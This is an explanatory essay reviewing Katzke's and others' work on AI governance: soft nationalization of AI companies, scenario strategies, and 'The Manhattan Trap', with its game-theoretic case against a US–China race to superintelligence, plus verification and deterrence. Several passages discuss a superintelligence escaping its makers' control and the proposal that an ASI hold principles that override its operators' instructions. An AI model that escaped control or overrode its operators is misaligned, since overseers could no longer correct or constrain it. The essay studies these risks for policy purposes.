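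In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predicted that the US government would gradually take control of leading AI companies as its security worries grew. They expected it to buy the companies outright only as a last resort, because several are worth over $1 trillion, AI is integrated with the rest of their business, and American politicians dislike state ownership. They listed 13 sets of policy tools, most of which range from mild to drastic. Under shareholding, for instance, the government might buy a minority stake, take a special share with a veto, acquire a majority or buy the whole company. They stressed that they were describing these tools, not recommending them.

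A commenter named Akash replied on LessWrong that the authors were treating AI like a normal technology. He thought that if the government became truly alarmed about superintelligence, it would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. One of the authors answered that a government can control what it cares about, such as military uses, without owning anything. He also thought it quite possible that politicians would take time to become that alarmed, and that if they took three to five years, the government might try some of the milder tools in the meantime. An earlier paper that Katzke wrote with Wasil and colleagues gives Akash some support. Published a month before, it said the United States "would likely nationalize AI development" if it detected runaway AI progress. The two papers can both be right only if gradual control is a forecast for the period before such an emergency.

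Events have so far favoured gradual control. In 2025 the government took a stake in Intel, which fits the mildest form of shareholding, though Intel is a chipmaker, not a leading AI developer. In early 2026 the Department of War clashed with Anthropic over military use of its AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* credits the dispute with bringing the question of nationalisation into public view. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American AI company to be labelled this way, according to TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company hand over its technology, according to Claw Times' summary of reporting in *The Atlantic*.

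Cheng and Katzke were right that the government would use tools short of ownership. They were less accurate about its timing and motive. In their illustrative scenario, the government starts requiring AI companies to do military work in late 2029, after a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons. The real confrontation came more than three years earlier and grew out of a contract dispute with an American company.

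In December 2024, Martin, Bullock and Katzke returned to scenario planning in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, which compares three global strategies. They varied how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align with its developers' intended goals. They judged cooperative development best when there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. Seeking a strategic advantage over rivals becomes more viable when there is less time or alignment is moderately difficult, especially if cooperation looks unlikely, but it has the greatest inherent risk. A global moratorium might be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but they considered it the least achievable of the three.

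This comparison shows a government what to do in each future but not which future to expect, a weakness Katzke had identified in scenario planning at the start of the year. In the comments, one of the authors agreed that putting probabilities on the scenarios would probably favour a moratorium more than their analysis had, especially for anyone who thinks that short timelines or hard alignment are likely, though two years later there is still no moratorium.

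Katzke was an author of a paper that identified circumstances in which seeking an advantage over rivals might be the better option. The same month, in a paper that cites two of these earlier works, he and Futerman argued that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating.

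## His argument that a race to superintelligence defeats itself

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give whoever had it "complete dominance", and that the United States had to build it before China did. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as a person. Katzke and Futerman responded in December with *The Manhattan Trap*.

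Their paper argues that anyone who holds the racers' assumptions about ASI should not want a race. It doesn't try to show that those assumptions are true. Someone who rejects them won't learn from the paper how dangerous ASI is, but also lacks the usual reason for racing to build it.

The first assumption is that ASI gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that not even nuclear powers could deter that state. Katzke and Futerman think this would require ASI to bring a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and to stop nuclear powers from credibly threatening to retaliate. The second assumption is that governments understand this and care above all about survival, a view of states that international relations scholars call defensive realism. On this view, states race because they fear coming second.

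The political scientist James Fearon doubts the first assumption. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that even AGI could not guarantee a first strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The defender can use decoys and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker can never rehearse the strike under real conditions. If he is right, winning the race brings less of an advantage, and rivals have less reason to attack whoever is about to win. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that fear of such a strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike is impossible.

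### Three dangers

Nuclear powers have avoided fighting each other largely because each could retaliate after an attack. A rival that expected an American ASI to remove that ability would have to either stop the project or accept permanent subordination. Katzke and Futerman think the rival might try a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war.

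They see three ways for the United States to escape this danger. Its rivals might not realise what ASI means, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. It might hide the project, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Better protection against spies doesn't help much either, because rivals who can't keep pace by stealing the research have more reason to attack.

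In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the danger of war seriously but give reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy a rival's AI programme, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war with another over what looks like harmless computing. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The first reason doesn't apply to Katzke and Futerman's argument, which assumes that leaders understand ASI. The others are stronger objections, because a rival could understand ASI and still decide that no attack was worth the risk.

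A state that avoided war would still have to control the superintelligence it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own assumption makes losing control both more dangerous and more likely. A system able to defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped their control. It would also have to stay ahead of every rival AI, which probably means that AI has begun to automate AI research and that capabilities are rising too fast for anyone to develop new methods of control. The greater danger follows almost by definition, but the greater likelihood depends on a judgement about how fast AI would advance.

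Aschenbrenner answered that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman argue that a large lead would invite attack, while a small one would leave no time for that work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. They acknowledge the reply from supporters of racing that safety researchers may need the most capable systems to make progress at all.

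If the United States won and kept control, the few people in command of the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over China. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory would probably destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. They suggest that an ASI would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Katzke now lists a similar idea, law-following AI, among his interests.

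This danger gives citizens a strong reason to oppose a race, but it is a weak basis for predicting that governments will avoid one. A state that puts survival first, as the argument assumes, has no particular reason to care whether it survives as a democracy, and the officials who decide to race may themselves end up in command.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to. Many racers accept that a race is dangerous but think they have no choice, an argument the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises as "if we don't build it, then they will". That argument describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both end up worse off than if neither had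 raced.

Their payoff table seems to contain a slip. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, it gives 2 to a country that holds back while its rival races and 0 to the rival. Restraint would then always pay, and there would be no dilemma. Swapping those payoffs makes the table match their text:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
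| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p to the United States, because it gets 10 if China does the same and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1/9, so the United States does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that China will too.

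Katzke and Futerman's claim that trust can be far from perfect when a race is bad enough rests on this arithmetic. But their numbers are only illustrative, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, p has to exceed 1/2. If racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, racing is always the better choice and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

One of their own examples ends in a race. The United States is about to build ASI and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. So it builds, despite the risk of human extinction. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building ASI below 10%. Optimism about control makes restraint much harder to secure, because a government that put its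 own risk at 1% would need to be more than 99% sure that China would not build ASI.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the central question, whether a country does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint, to one inequality. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

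Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore has an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a cost of c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, mutual caution is stable, but so is a mutual race. For example, if a cautious country would still win 30% of the time, accelerating is worthwhile only if the gap between first and second place is more than five times the shared cost. Despite its title, the report leaves open which game the United States and China are in.

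In a longer version of the model, Abraham and colleagues include the returns that countries earn before anyone reaches AGI. If accelerating pays better during that time, the shared danger has to be greater to keep both sides cautious. Katzke and Futerman do not include these returns, and AI companies already earn money from each step towards more capable systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma in stages. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and a mutual race 2. The dangers of a race lower the value of a mutual race to 1, but racing alone is still worth the most. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate everyone lower the value of racing alone to 3, the same as mutual restraint. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise mutual restraint to 5 for the benefits of cooperation. They warn that only the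 order of the numbers matters, but the order is enough to show that a terrible mutual race doesn't create a trust dilemma by itself. Katzke and Futerman can reply that war, loss of control and tyranny also threaten a country that races alone, although such a country would have less need to cut corners.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose between racing and pausing, and vary four things:

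- the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard
- how much better it is to win than to lose
- how bad an uncontrolled ASI would be, compared with the benefit of a safe win
- how uncertain it is that ASI can be built

They assume that a pause is perfectly safe and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The model produces four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause whatever the other does, and in Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The fourth world is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

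Roussel and colleagues find that Preemption dominates when the rivals are nearly equal, but their formulas allow a trust dilemma even then. For two well-informed and exactly equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, racing is the only stable outcome if an uncontrolled ASI is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, and above that both pause. A government that equates losing control with extinction could easily be above 1.6, while one that thinks it no worse than domination by a rival, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, is well below it. The model is less favorable to restraint than Katzke and Futerman's, because a pause only delays ASI and somebody still wins. It also leaves out war and tyranny.

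Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. Much of this evidence predates President Trump's second term, and it includes the Biden executive order that he revoked. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's more recent view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Support for the trust dilemma is also less independent than it looks, since Leonard Dung co-wrote three of these replies. But a separate RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

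### Whether speed is the danger

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. If they are right, China may be easier to trust than advocates of a race suppose, though loud American talk of a race could persuade it to start racing. They also propose a form of cooperation that needs little trust. No country wants its rival to lose control of an ASI, so each has reason to share what it learns about safety, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

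Sarah Kreps argues in her essay that the most dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got and may misjudge them. She thinks fast and open development would shorten that period, and that AGI could then help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. Her case depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress, for instance through published test results and visible computing power. Katzke and Futerman criticize a secret race for a weapon, which she does not defend. But her worry applies to their remedy too, because an agreement that kept ASI just out of reach for years could leave each side guessing whether the other was cheating.

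### Verification and enforcement

Arms control inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that they learn military secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe had argued that arms control therefore works best when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but think ASI meets both. An ASI project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no economy yet depends on ASI. If states kept ASI training sites apart from the computers that run their military AI, inspectors would learn few secrets. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

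Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. In their 2025 essay, they put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so alike and so entangled that inspection would expose too much. They apply this to both current systems and future AGI. Katzke and Futerman can answer that they want to control only ASI, but inspectors would then need to be able to recognise an ASI project.

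There may never be a distinct ASI project, because companies could reach ASI by improving their commercial models step by step in the same kind of data centre that serves their customers. An inspector could count the chips there and still not know what they were computing. Rendall and colleagues say that AI coding agents are arguably an early stage of the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This automation is happening inside commercial labs, where it looks like ordinary software development. It makes Katzke and Futerman's fear of a sudden jump more plausible, but it weakens their claim that the work leading up to the jump would stand out.

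A government could also race while denying it, by signing a treaty, starting no project of its own and letting its companies carry on, which they would do for the revenue alone. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single rational actor, so their model leaves out firms with their own interests. To prevent this kind of racing, an agreement would have to limit what companies may train. That would restrict valuable commercial products, so the ban would not be as painless as they suggest.

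Hidden data centres are a smaller problem while the most advanced training needs so much power and so many chips. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or if better algorithms greatly reduced the scale of training needed. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithms will eventually let people build ASI on widely available hardware. Readers had raised much the same objection when Katzke and Bullock considered a permanent moratorium. Verification could still delay ASI, perhaps for a long time.

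Katzke and Futerman are surprisingly relaxed about enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, had written that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman reply that a race is so bad for everyone that no rational state would cheat if it had even limited trust in the others, and that the prospect of conflict may be enough to deter cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong, with severe economic sanctions as a baseline, and might need to respond to quite small violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have the better case, because a trust dilemma holds only while both governments see the dangers in much the same way, and a government that believes it has solved the control problem has a reason to cheat.

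### Deterrence as an alternative

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a policy based on the fear of conflict. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that no state would try to build superintelligence if it expected its rivals to wreck the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on its data centres.

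Hendrycks and his co-authors agree with Katzke and Futerman that rivals would see an ASI project as a threat to their survival and might attack it, and that a race would tempt governments to accept too high a risk of losing control. But Katzke and Futerman want an agreement that removes the reason to attack, while Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep the threat of attack credible because it deters everyone from racing.

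Part of *The Manhattan Trap* supports them. If a limited attack on a data centre is feasible and tempting, a state has good reason not to start an ASI project, with or without a treaty. If such an attack is as unlikely as Rendall and colleagues suspect, MAIM is a weaker deterrent, but a race is also less likely to cause a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether governments should pursue deterrence. Developers may protect their projects so well against hackers and saboteurs that only missiles could stop them, and a government acting on bad intelligence might fire them. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, so deterrence could probably only delay ASI. They suggest that the delay could give countries time to negotiate, in which case the two approaches would complement each other.

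### The call for talks with China

The April 2025 version in AI Frontiers is shorter and more political. Katzke and Futerman open it with the nuclear arms race and President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of escalating to nuclear war. They cite Stargate, a private plan to spend $100 billion to $500 billion on data centres and other AI infrastructure, as a sign that the United States was moving towards an ASI race. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion, adjusted for inflation. The comparison proves little, because their own paper had distinguished a race to ASI from a general effort to stay ahead in technology.

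The article's main addition is a diplomatic plan. Katzke and Futerman wanted officials and technical experts from the United States and China to open a dialogue on ASI, reach a shared understanding of its dangers and develop ways to verify restraint. A wider international framework could follow, perhaps with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Vaynman and Volpe call that approach "fundamentally flawed" for the general-purpose models behind today's AI, because AI inspectors would see far more than nuclear inspectors, who see a fairly self-contained industry.

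Katzke and Futerman also thought Trump's unusual style of foreign policy might help him push China into talks. They wanted him to do this by firmly opposing ASI projects everywhere, including in the United States. Opposing the American projects matters more, because China has little reason to trust a country that is building ASI while wanting others to give it up.

The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, almost a year and a half after the article, though there is no sign that the article prompted it. Talks were the easiest step toward the agreement that Katzke and Futerman want. The two governments would also have to agree on how dangerous ASI is and find a way to check what companies are training.
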